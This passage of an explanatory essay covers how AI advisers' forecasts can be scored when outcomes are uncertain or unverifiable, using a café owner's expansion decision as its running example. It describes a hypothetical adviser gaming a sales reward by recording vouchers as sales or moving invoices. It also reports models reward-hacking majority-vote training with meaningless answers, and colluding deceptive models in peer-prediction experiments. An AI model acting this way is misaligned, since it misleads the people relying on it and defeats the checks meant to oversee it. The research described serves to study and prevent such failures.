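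Hudson proves that in every equilibrium she takes the best option and both advisers are honest about it. The main results assume that the advisers know the true probabilities. An adviser that knows more than its rival about a particular site can expect to win there, so it has a reason to steer her towards that site. Two copies of the same model would be about equally informed, but they could share mistakes, which the competition would not penalize. In Hudson's small experiments, training on this reward improved accuracy and could remove manipulative behaviour that a model had already learned.

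### Forecasts that change their own outcome

An adviser may be able to influence the result even when there is only one option. A confident forecast might help the owner get a larger loan and fit out the shop properly, while a gloomy one might make her cut the opening budget.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls a forecast honest if it matches the forecaster's beliefs about what will happen once the forecast is public. In the paper's example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers see the prediction and decide whether to withdraw their money. The table applies the Brier score to the paper's formula for how readers react.

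| Published chance of a run | Actual chance after publication | Expected Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Three of these forecasts are honest, and forecasts of 10 percent and 90 percent get the same Brier score, although the first leaves the bank fairly safe and the second probably ruins it. Announcing that a run is certain scores best, even though that forecast is slightly dishonest and makes a run almost inevitable.

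Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when people's reactions to a forecast can change the outcome, an honest forecast usually doesn't get the best score. They assume that the forecaster knows how people will react and maximizes its expected score, and that both the scoring rule and the reaction are smooth. If the reaction is drawn at random from a broad enough range of possibilities, then with probability 1 no honest forecast strictly between 0 and 100 percent gets the best score. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities.

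For yes/no questions, a designer who knows a limit on how much the forecast can influence the outcome can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as desired. But the stakes then vary absurdly with the probability. In the paper's example, an expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near 2/3 and a few cents when it is near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

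Another remedy is to keep the outcome fixed during training while the model adjusts its forecast. The model then learns to predict the outcome and gets no reward for influencing it. Training on past events works this way, since the model's answers can't change them. Ordinary reinforcement learning with live clients does not, because it reinforces any answer that precedes a high reward, including one that earned the reward by changing what the client did.

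Training on past events is not a complete safeguard either. Hudson points out that a model might learn to search for whichever forecast would score best, and then do the same when its forecasts can influence the outcome. Competition between companies could also favour models whose forecasts come true because they influenced events.

Boeken and colleagues show that forecasts conditional on people's decisions can avoid the circularity. A forecast of many Covid-19 cases may lead a government to impose social distancing, which then prevents the cases. Separate forecasts for distancing and no distancing can both be correct, provided that the forecast affects cases only through that decision. But the government will do only one of the two, so the forecast for the untested option again can't be scored against an outcome.

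### Tampering with the result

Someone who can't influence the event may still be able to influence the record of it, and large prediction markets have already given people reasons to try.

In November 2025, somebody made an unauthorized edit to the Institute for the Study of War's map of the war in Ukraine, adding a false Russian advance in the city of Myrnohrad. Polymarket used the map from the institute, an American research group, to settle bets on the war. 404 Media reported that the edit coincided with the resolution of a bet on the city, which suggests a motive but doesn't prove one.

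In March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of The Times of Israel, wrote that Polymarket bettors had pressed him to change his report of an Iranian missile strike near Beit Shemesh, and that some had threatened to kill him. Intercepted missiles didn't count for the bet. Fabian had no part in the market, but his description of the strike had become evidence for settling it.

A more reliable data source can make it harder to tamper with a measurement, but it can't stop bettors from causing the event they bet on. Gil (2026) reports in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* that Kalshi, another large exchange, will use The Weather Company's data to verify some of its weather markets. These bets pay out on a measurement, and heating a thermometer is easier than changing a city's weather. Paddison (2026) reports in *People are making wildfire bets on prediction markets* that some markets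 also take bets on wildfires, which a bettor could easily start.

An AI adviser that only writes text has fewer opportunities, but it can still influence its score if another model reads its advice when judging how things turned out. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, proposes that advice may shape the client's decision but must not influence the verdict used to pay the adviser. Suppose honest advice earns γ more on average than the best dishonest alternative when the verdict is independent. Let D be the most the adviser could gain from the client's decision itself, L the most that a change of verdict can alter its pay, and ε the most that its own report can shift the probabilities of the verdicts. Honesty still pays if

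γ > D + 2Lε.

If pay can vary by £100 and the report can shift the verdict's probabilities by 2 percentage points, honest advice needs an advantage of more than £4 plus D. Raising the pay can outweigh the adviser's interest in the decision, but it can't fix a corruptible verdict, because it raises the reward for corrupting the verdict by the same factor as the reward for honest advice. Della Penna therefore recommends verdicts based on evidence that the adviser didn't write, such as hidden tests or later audits.

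A model that can act in the world has more ways to interfere. Suppose the café owner gives her adviser access to the till software, her email and the shop's social media accounts, and its reward depends on October's sales. It could record gift vouchers as sales, or ask her accountant to move a September invoice into October. If it had forecast failure, it could order too little milk. These examples extrapolate from what people have done for money, but a reward based on outcomes would reinforce such actions whenever they worked and nobody noticed.

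Developers can block the crudest forms of gaming by choosing the question and the records that will answer it in advance, and by keeping the model away from those records. They could use the owner's bank statements instead of a till that the model can edit. But the model could still reach £11,000 by selling coffee for less than it costs to make. The bank statements would correctly show that the shop had met its target, but the owner would have lost money on every cup.

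## Scoring answers against other people's answers

Some questions, such as what the café owner would have earned from the option she rejected, will never have a result to record or tamper with. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) gives other examples, including the effect of a policy, events too distant to wait for, and whether a post counts as misinformation. For such questions, there is little to compare an answer with except other people's answers.

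*Peer prediction* pays each reporter according to how well their report predicts someone else's. The payment rule needs careful design, because simply paying people when their reports agree gives them a reason to lie.

### Why paying for agreement fails

Suppose the owner asks several people to spend an hour each on Mill Street and tell her whether it was busy or quiet. Everyone starts out thinking there is an 80 percent chance that the site is good. At a good site, 90 percent of visitors would find the street busy, and at a poor one 40 percent would.

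A visitor who finds the street quiet lowers her estimate that the site is good from 80 percent to 40, but she still expects the next visitor to find it busy with 60 percent probability (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4). If the owner pays her for matching the next visitor's answer, she does best by saying "busy". A visitor who found the street busy also does best by saying "busy", so the owner pays for identical answers that tell him nothing about the site.

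Peer prediction turns each report into a forecast. Someone who found the street busy should give the next visitor an 85 percent chance of saying "busy", and someone who found it quiet should give 60 percent. The owner therefore treats the word "busy" as a forecast of 85 percent and the word "quiet" as a forecast of 60 percent, and applies a proper scoring rule. These are the expected Brier scores (lower is better):

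| What the visitor found | Score for saying "busy" | Score for saying "quiet" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Busy | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Quiet | 0.30 | 0.24 |

An honest visitor now gets the better score in both rows, but only if the other visitors are honest. If they all said "busy" without leaving home, each would score 0.02, far better than the honest average of 0.15. The owner also needs all the percentages in the example to turn their answers into forecasts.

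### Answers that are more common than predicted

Dražen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) works without that knowledge. Each visitor gives an answer and also predicts what share of visitors will give each answer. An answer then earns

ln (actual share / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric one. A separate payment rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose the site is poor and a large crowd visits, so that 60 percent say "quiet". Visitors who found the street busy predicted that 15 percent would say "quiet", and those who found it quiet predicted 40 percent. The geometric mean of the predictions is 27 percent, so "quiet" is much more common than predicted and scores 0.80, while "busy" scores −0.54. At a good site, "quiet" would score −0.50 and "busy" 0.09. A visitor doesn't know which kind of site it is, but one who found the street quiet can expect an average score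 of 0.28 for saying so and −0.29 for saying "busy".

This works because people take their own opinion as a sign that others share it, so they expect it to be more common than the rest of the crowd predicts. An answer can earn a reward even if only a minority gives it.

Prelec's proof assumes a large crowd with shared starting beliefs, but not that the question has a true answer, so the method also suits matters of opinion. The method could give a hundred shop owners a reason to say honestly whether a second shop is worth a year of busy evenings, but their answers wouldn't show whether it is worth it to this owner.

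Neither scheme creates information about the street. The visitors bring it, and the payment gives them a reason to pass it on.

### A market that resolves itself

The truth serum collects everyone's answers at once. Srinivasan and colleagues also wanted to combine them into a single forecast, so they adapted the prediction market.

1. The market displays a starting probability that the answer to a question is yes.
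2. People arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier reports, takes into account what they know privately, and reports a new probability.
3. After each report, the market stops with a fixed probability α.
4. The last report, r, then takes the place of the outcome. Someone who moved the probability from p_old to p_new receives b · [r · ln(p_new / p_old) + (1 − r) · ln((1 − p_new) / (1 − p_old))], where b sets the stakes.
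5. The last k people to report receive a flat fee instead.

The payment follows the logarithmic market scoring rule, but uses the last forecast in place of the event's outcome. If the owner's accountant moves the market from 50 to 70 percent, the last forecast is 80 percent, and the rule's scaling parameter b is £100, she earns £16.70.

The last reporter has seen every earlier report, so their forecast should be the best available substitute for the truth. But someone who reports shortly before them could mislead them and gain by it, because two forecasts that agree score higher when both are confident. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the market stands at 50 percent and one person's information justifies 49 percent. If that person is honest, the next reporter also says about 49 percent, and the match between the two scores −0.693. If the person claims 99 percent, the next reporter,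 who knows very little, believes it and says about 99 percent, and the match scores −0.055.

Between anyone whose pay depends on their report and the report that settles the payment, there are k informed people who receive flat fees. Their information reduces the effect of a lie at least as fast as (1 − δ)^k shrinks, where δ measures how informative the least informed person is. For the Mill Street visitors, honesty is strictly best under the paper's formula once k is 23. To score about 20 visitors, the owner would then need to set α to 1/43 so that the market averages 43 visitors, which is a lot for one street.

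The main theorem states that honesty is an equilibrium. As long as everyone else reports honestly and trusts the earlier reports, anyone who lies expects to earn less. It rests on several assumptions:

- People are perfectly rational, care only about their average payment and share the same starting beliefs, and everyone knows this.
- Each person has private information that says at least a little about the answer, and different information leads to different beliefs.
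- Once the true answer is fixed, one person's information is independent of another's.

Ordinary prediction markets need nearly all of this too. But they end with a real event, which can expose a mistake that everyone made.

Honesty isn't the only equilibrium. Everyone could report the same number whatever they know, but then every scored payment after the first would be zero because nobody would improve on the previous report. Everyone could also swap "yes" and "no", which earns them as much as honesty, but Srinivasan and colleagues consider it exceedingly unlikely that people would coordinate on this. A variant that scores each person against someone a fixed, even number of steps later has a worse equilibrium, in which people alternate between reporting 0 and 100 percent and all earn infinite amounts. Scoring everybody against the same final report avoids this.

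The paper contains no experiments, and it describes earlier tests of such schemes as limited, with mixed results.

### Markets that resolve on evidence

A self-resolving market produces a number but no reasons for it. Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, pay traders for their evidence as well as their forecasts. Their main example is a market on which language model is best at some task. A piece of evidence is a test question with its answer, and each model either gets it right or doesn't. A trader can submit a probability, some evidence or both, and receives

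β(R_new) · ln p_new − β(R_old) · ln p_old.

Each p is the probability given to the option that wins, R is the quality of all the evidence collected so far, and β sets the stakes and falls as R rises. Without new evidence, this is the ordinary logarithmic rule. Suppose a trader's evidence lowers β from £100 to £90 when the market probability is 50 percent for each of two models. Even if she leaves the probabilities unchanged, she earns £6.93 whichever model wins. If the market probability were 90 percent for one model and she agreed with it, she would earn £3.25 on average, so evidence pays most when the market is uncertain.

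If an outside event will settle the question, the market resolves when that event occurs. Otherwise it resolves after collecting K pieces of evidence. It computes the share θ of the evidence that supports each option, then picks the winner at random, with probability proportional to exp(θ/τ).

The lottery is meant to discourage traders from hiding evidence that hurts their bets. Full honesty is strictly best for a trader when an outside event settles the market. When the evidence settles it, Hossain and colleagues prove that a trader can gain at most ε by withholding evidence, and the designer can make ε as small as desired by raising τ.

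But a high τ makes the lottery more like a coin toss. Suppose one model gets 70 percent of the test questions right and another gets 50 percent. With τ at 0.1, the better model wins the lottery 88 percent of the time, but the theorem only limits the shift in the odds from a trader with 5 percent of the evidence to 25 percentage points. With τ at 1, that limit falls to 2.5 points, but the better model wins only 55 percent of the time. Hossain and colleagues reply that the lottery is needed only to pay the traders, and that anyone who wants the answer can look at the evidence.

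The proof doesn't cover fabricated evidence, so a language model reads each submission and rejects anything irrelevant, wrong or already submitted. For a limited time afterwards, traders can bid for the right to challenge the model's verdict. The winning bidder stakes money and writes a counter-argument, and the model decides again after reading the whole exchange. A successful challenger gets the stake back with a small reward, and an unsuccessful one loses it. Hossain and colleagues rejected peer prediction as a way to screen evidence, because people who hold bets would approve only the evidence that helps them.

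The market's ground truth depends on the judge. Appeals go to the same model, so if it consistently misjudges some kind of evidence, an honest challenger may lose money on a correct challenge, and a trader who notices the error can keep exploiting it. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is a central point of failure and expect better models to make fewer errors, but they haven't tested the market. For the café question, counting evidence would also share the flaw of factual precision, because a statement about the flats would count as much as one about the lease.

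### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tried peer prediction on language models. A separate model, which they call the expert, estimates how likely model B's answer is, once after reading model A's answer and once without it. Model A's score is

ln P(B's answer, given A's answer) − ln P(B's answer),

summed over the other models and over all the experts. The expert never has to decide whether an answer is right, so it can be much weaker than the models it scores.

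In the training experiment, the researchers first damaged Llama-3.1-8B by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to repair it by training it on 120,000 pairs of answers, one with a high peer prediction score and one with a low score. Four copies of the model wrote the answers, and one of them was instructed to deceive. The questions came from a set of 37,079 on subjects such as maths, medicine and law, and the researchers used the answer keys only to measure accuracy. The expert had 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the model being trained. Training on these pairs recovered most of the lost accuracy, and more than training on the direct ratings of a judge with 7 billion parameters.

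The researchers also tested whether the scores separated honest answers from deceptive ones. Direct ratings did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction did better as the size gap grew, and still worked when the model was more than 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. The less a juror can work out alone, the more the juror relies on a witness, so honest testimony helps more and lies do more damage.

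The results vary between pairs of models. A 360-million-parameter expert scored the honest version of a 3-billion-parameter model above the deceptive version on 80 percent of questions. A 3-billion-parameter expert did the same for a 7-billion-parameter model on only 44 percent of questions, below the 50 percent expected by chance.

Telling right answers from wrong ones is harder still. This table shows the correlation between each method's scores and whether the answers were correct.

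| Size of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Correlations with a right-or-wrong label tend to be low, so their signs and order matter more than their size. Peer prediction is the better method when the judge is weak, but it does harm when the judge is strong, because wrong answers then tend to score higher. A developer has to find out which case applies. Qiu and colleagues suggest testing several experts on a small set of questions with known answers, so the method still requires some questions that can be verified.

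How well peer prediction scores track accuracy also depends on the subject. Across groups of questions, the correlation between average score and average accuracy was about 0.8 in maths and biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Business advice depends heavily on knowledge and judgement, so its correlation is probably nearer the bottom of that range. All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier.

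### Collusion and empty answers

If all the models gave the same empty answer to every question, each answer would be easy to predict. The schemes therefore score only how much a report improves on a forecast made without it, so an answer that the expert could have predicted anyway scores nothing. Qiu and colleagues prove that, when everyone shares the same starting beliefs, no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher score than honesty does. Distorting an answer can't add information, so it can't make the answer a better predictor of the others.

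They also extend the result to participants who start with different beliefs, provided that the pools of participants and experts are large and diverse, but the required size is an obstacle. If the two constants that measure how much beliefs vary add up to 1, a question with four options needs about 720 models in each role to guarantee with 95 percent confidence that nobody gains more than 0.1 by lying. For free text of up to a thousand characters, the same formula gives about 800,000. The bound may be far higher than necessary, but the experiments used a handful of models, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

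Qiu and colleagues prove that a single liar loses among honest participants, but they leave collusion among liars as an open problem. In their tests with four copies of Llama-3.1-8B and an expert with 7 billion parameters, honest answers scored higher than deceptive ones when one copy was deceptive, but lower when two or three were. With an expert of 360 million parameters, honest answers still scored higher when two copies were deceptive, but results were mixed with three.

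Models can produce the same effect without colluding. In the theory, an honest answer is the one a model believes. If several models believe the same false thing, their answers predict each other well, and the score rewards the mistake.

### When the peers share their mistakes

In the Mill Street example, suppose five visitors all go in the same hour on market day, and each truthfully reports that the street is busy. If the owner treats their reports as independent, the estimated chance that the site is good rises from 80 percent to 99.6 percent. But the visitors all saw the same crowd, so their reports together provide only as much evidence as one, which justifies 90 percent. Every payment scheme described here would still reward them for agreeing.

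Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may be in a similar position. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, it happened 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random.

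Some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong options are more tempting than others, not because the models are alike. The cause makes little difference when one model's answers are scored against another's, because the score rewards a shared mistake either way.

Choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might hope. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they had neither in common. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers know of no public link between the two. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as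 the models become more capable. Better models make fewer mistakes, but comparing their answers with another model's is less likely to reveal the ones that remain.

Shared mistakes also distort direct ratings. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark free-text answers from other models as right or wrong, and measured how much each judge's answers overlapped with those of each model it marked, beyond what their accuracy would predict. The judges gave higher marks to models whose answers were more like their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. The link weakened but remained after accounting for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model right 71 percent of the time and a larger Llama model right 67 percent of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

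Qiu and colleagues tested whether peer prediction merely rewards similarity. They used models from three different families, with as many deceptive participants as honest ones, and weaker experts were still better than stronger ones at telling the two groups apart. This suggests the method can detect deliberate lies even when the honest models aren't copies of one another. The test doesn't address sincere mistakes that all the models share, which are the bigger worry for advice.

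Differences between models carry useful information. When Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on weaker models' answers, the stronger ones gained more where the two had made different mistakes. A developer could create such differences by giving each model different evidence. For the café question, one model might read the accounts, another the draft lease, and another a two-week count of passers-by. Agreement between them would be stronger evidence than agreement between three models that had all read the letting agent's listing, though all three could still tend to underestimate wages.

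## Checking whether answers agree with one another

A developer can also check a model's answers against each other. Suppose the café owner asks her adviser on Monday how likely the new shop is to meet its October sales target, and it answers 70 percent. On Tuesday, in a fresh conversation, she asks how likely the shop is to miss the target, and it gives 40 percent. The two chances must add up to 100 percent, but these add up to 110, so she can tell months before October that at least one answer is wrong.

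A set of probabilities is *coherent* if together they obey the laws of probability. Coherent probabilities can still all be wrong, but testing for coherence needs no records, outcomes or other people. It therefore works on forecasts that nobody can score, such as how the shop would do in ten years, or how an option she rejects would have turned out.

### Four checks on the café forecast

The answers in the last column are invented, and each set breaks its rule.

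| Check | What the owner asks | Rule | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | Will the shop meet its target? Will it miss it? | The two add up to 100% | 70%, 40% |
| Paraphrase | Will October sales reach £11,000? Will the shop take £11,000 or more in October? | The two are equal | 70%, 55% |
| Conjunction | Will people be living in 100 of the flats by October? Will the shop meet its target? Will both happen? | "Both" is no likelier than either event alone | 50%, 70%, 60% |
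| Conditional probability | Will people be living in 100 of the flats by October? If so, will the shop meet its target? Will both happen? | First × second = third | 50%, 80%, 30% |

An adviser that knows nothing can pass the first three checks by answering 50 percent to every question, but it fails the fourth because 50 percent of 50 percent is 25 percent, not 50 percent.

### Measuring a contradiction with bets

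Betting gives a way to measure how bad a contradiction is. If the adviser had to trade at its own stated chances, a bettor could sell it one share for 70p that pays £1 if the shop meets its target, and another for 40p that pays £1 if the shop misses. The bettor would collect £1.10 and pay out exactly £1 whatever happens in October, making a profit of 10p on two shares, or 5p per share.

A set of bets that wins in every case is a *Dutch book*. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the largest guaranteed profit as their measure of incoherence:

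profit = max over stakes b of [ min over possible outcomes of Σ bᵢ · (oᵢ − pᵢ) ], with Σ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, oᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and bᵢ is the stake, which is negative for a bet against the event. In the café case, the best stakes are −½ on each event. The result also equals the size of the smallest change that makes the answers coherent, which here means moving each answer by 0.05, to 65 and 35 percent.

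Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use the logarithmic market scoring rule instead. Their bettor moves the adviser's probabilities to new, coherent values and earns the improvement in the logarithmic score. If f is the stated chance of an event and g the stated chance of its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

V = −2 ln( √(f(1 − g)) + √((1 − f)g) ).

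Answers of 70 and 40 percent give a V of about 0.011. Paleka and colleagues count a V of 0.01 or more as a failure, and answers of 50 and 60 percent would score roughly 0.01.

The two measures differ near the extremes. Answers of 89 and 1 percent add up to 90, which also misses 100 by ten points, so the profit per unit staked is again 0.05, but V rises to 0.057. The higher V seems right, since the first answer implies an 11 percent chance that the shop misses its target and the second puts that chance at 1 percent.

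For the conditional check, let a be the chance of the first event, b the chance of the second if the first happens, and c the chance of both. Then

V = −2 ln( √(abc) + √((1 − ab)(1 − c)) ).

Answering 50 percent to everything scores 0.069, about seven times the threshold.

### Are consistent forecasters more accurate?

Paleka and colleagues tested whether contradictory answers predict bad forecasts. They collected 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles, all with known outcomes. A language model wrote questions logically related to these, and another rejected sets whose logic didn't hold. The forecasters, built on models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, answered each question separately.

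The table gives the correlation between a forecaster's average violation V and its average Brier score. Lower is better for both, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters were more accurate. P and Q are any two events. The last column is worked out from the rules.

| Check | Rule | Forecasting sites | News | Does "always 50%" pass? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | P and not-P add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
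| Paraphrase | Equivalent questions get equal answers | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, Q is at least as likely | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
| And–or | P + Q = "both" + "at least one" | 0.20 | 0.02 | Yes |
| And | "Both" stays within the limits that P and Q set | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Or | "At least one" stays within its limits | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
| But | "At least one" = P + "Q without P" | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
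| Conditional | P × "Q if P" = "both" | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| Double conditional | The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
| Expected evidence | P is the weighted average of "P if Q" and "P if not Q" | 0.20 | −0.11 | Yes |

On the news questions, the three checks that a forecaster would fail by always answering 50 percent have the three highest correlations. A plausible reason is that passing them requires some understanding of how events are connected, whereas a forecaster can pass most of the others by being vague.

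Each correlation is based on only about a dozen forecasters, so it is rough. The link between consistency and accuracy may also exist partly because better models do better on both. Paleka and colleagues compared the Brier scores with error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and found correlations of 0.55 on the forecasting-site questions and 0.38 on the news questions. For all ten consistency checks combined, the correlations with Brier scores were 0.62 and 0.49. Consistency predicted accuracy a little better than general knowledge did, but with so few forecasters the difference could be due to chance.

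Those models date from 2024. Andrews and Sarkar tested fifteen, including much newer ones such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They gave each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for the chance that the next day's return would fall in a given range. The fourteen questions covered four ranges and all their combinations, so the researchers knew exactly how the answers should relate to one another.

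The rankings by coherence and by accuracy matched closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But the guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, a hundredfold difference, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Large differences in coherence therefore came with small differences in accuracy, at least on stock returns, which are hard to predict. Some of the newer models may also have seen the outcomes in training, which would distort their accuracy scores.

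Adding the remark "I had coffee this morning, by the way" to the prompt made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts significantly less coherent. A note saying that the user's gut feeling was around 70 percent reduced coherence even more, and so did a relevant news headline. Averaging five repeated answers helped only a little, because 95 percent of the answers were identical every time.

Asking all fourteen questions in one prompt almost eliminated the contradictions. That may be good news, since it suggests the model can reason across related events, but a model that simply made the numbers add up would probably give the same result without knowing any more about the stock. Similarly, if the café owner asked for both chances at once, the adviser would probably say 70 and 30, and she would lose the clue that it was unsure.

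### Correcting the contradictions afterwards

If contradictions are associated with bad forecasts, removing them might improve the forecasts. Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster to try this. It takes a question, writes a related one, gets forecasts for both from an ordinary model, and returns the first forecast as the bettor would have adjusted it. For the café answers of 70 and 40 percent, it would return about 65 percent.

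One round of correction doesn't guarantee consistency. If three wordings of a question get 50, 60 and 70 percent, correcting each against the next gives about 55 for the first and 65 for the second, which still disagree. The researchers therefore repeated the correction up to four times. With GPT-4o-mini, this reduced violations of the checks used in the correction, especially negation, but it didn't reliably improve results on the other checks or the accuracy of the forecasts.

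This seems to conflict with a known theorem, which Dragonevskiy (2026) restates and extends in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*. The theorem says that moving incoherent forecasts to the nearest coherent ones improves their total Brier score in every possible outcome. The café example shows why this guarantees so little. Here is the total Brier score for the two forecasts (lower is better).

| | Shop meets the target | Shop misses the target |
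| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% and 40% | 0.250 | 0.850 |
| 65% and 35% | 0.245 | 0.845 |

The guaranteed gain is only 0.005, the sum of the squared corrections. The rest of the error comes from not knowing how the shop will do, and adjusting the same two numbers can't reduce that. The guarantee also covers only the total error. If the shop meets its target, the forecast she asked for on Monday gets worse, because the correction moved it from 70 to 65.

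### Training against contradictions

A developer could instead use the size of the Dutch book as a penalty during training. The economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) argues for this in *Revealed Rationality*. The penalty needs no labels or human ratings. A computer can generate any number of related questions and quickly find the best bets against the answers. The penalty also covers every constraint the laws of probability place on those answers, so a model with a penalty of zero would pass any other coherence test of them.

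Andrews proposes similar penalties for inconsistent choices. If an adviser prefers opening a second shop to refurbishing, refurbishing to buying a new oven, and buying the oven to opening the shop, no fixed set of goals can explain its advice. Older theorems in economics give exact conditions for a set of choices to fit some goal, and each provides a number to penalize.

But Andrews says the penalty doesn't determine which beliefs and goals the model ends up with. A perfectly coherent model has a definite set of each, and "both could be terrible". For example, an adviser that always recommended borrowing more could be entirely consistent. He therefore wants the penalty to complement other training signals, though he doesn't test it.

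Dragonevskiy trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Every run included true-or-false questions with known answers. Some runs also penalized the model for the profit a bettor could make from inconsistent answers to a statement and its negation, or to the same question in Russian and English. A second experiment also applied the Brier score to those statements in the bets that were known to be true or false. "Contradiction" below is the median profit from negation bets, and "chains" are questions that combine two comparisons to reach a third.

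| Training | Contradiction | Accuracy on new facts | Accuracy on chains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment: facts only | 0.331 | 86% | 95% |
| First experiment: facts and penalty | 0.003 | 79% | 70% |
| Second experiment: facts only | 0.282 | 83% | 94% |
| Second experiment: facts, penalty and Brier score | 0.0015 | 85% | 91% |

The penalty almost eliminated the contradictions in both experiments. In the first experiment, however, two of the four runs fell to chance level on the chain questions. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse. In one, the model gave 50 percent to everything, and in the other it gave extreme, mutually consistent answers unrelated to the truth.

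Adding the Brier score largely fixed this, and eight of ten runs stayed healthy by the registered test. It worked because the known answers tied the probabilities to facts, which the penalty can't do. The fix was less reliable on a model with 7 billion parameters, where one run in four still collapsed. These are small experiments by one author, but the theory predicts these failures, since both kinds of collapsed model satisfy the checks they were trained on.

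### Rewarding the majority answer

A simpler way to reward agreement doesn't use probabilities. The model answers the same question many times, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 if it doesn't. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model this way, with 32 answers per problem and no answer key.

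At first it worked well. With two of the three training sets, the model did about as well on new competition problems as one trained on the correct answers. At its peak, each version solved about twice as many of these problems as the untrained model.

On the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward rose sharply. The model had begun to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This earns the highest possible reward because 32 identical answers always agree.

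*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives a stranger example, from a smaller model trained on science questions. One question was about preparing a sugar solution and another was about the top speed of a wheel. The model reasoned its way to the correct result both times, 68.4 grams for the sugar and a formula for the wheel, but then gave 0 as its final answer to both and earned the full reward. An adviser trained like this might work through each owner's accounts and then tell all of them to start small and test demand.

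Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse. One is to stop training at the peak, which can be found using a small set of problems with known answers. Another is to take the majority answers from the original model once and keep them fixed. The last is to train on only the easiest third of the problems, identified by how strongly the model's answers agreed. Stopping early is hard to apply to advice because it needs some answers that a grader can confirm.

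### Why majority answers help at all

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains why rewarding a wrong majority answer to a problem often doesn't make the model worse at that problem. Training adds up the adjustments from a large batch of problems and applies the total to one shared set of parameters. In the paper's measurements, a problem's own contribution made up less than 1 percent of the change in the model's answers to it. The harm from wrong labels depends on whether they all push the parameters in the same direction.

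Across five models, the expected update from majority answers pointed in the same direction as the expected update from correct answers, within measurement error. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82 percent of those problems.

Random mistakes mostly make learning slower. If each reward is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the expected update is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With 30 percent of the rewards flipped, it is 40 percent of its normal size but still points in the right direction. When researchers flipped the same share of rewards systematically, choosing the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, the update no longer pointed in the right direction.

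They conclude that majority rewards should fail where mistakes follow a pattern, as widely held misconceptions do. Majority rewards may therefore work poorly for advice. If a model tends to leave out wages when it assesses a new shop, its majority answers will be wrong in the same direction for café owners, barbers and florists, and a larger batch won't correct the error. Even in maths, the model trained on correct answers did better than the one trained with majority rewards.

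### Keeping the answers varied

Another way to prevent collapse is to reward variety. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, studied how strong such a reward has to be. In their simplest model, training on a single question rewards agreement and also pulls the *n* possible answers towards equal probability, with strength c. There are three regimes:

- If c is below 1/n, the model always settles on one leading answer, almost always the one that led at the start.
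- If c is above n/(4(n − 1)), all the answers end up equally likely.
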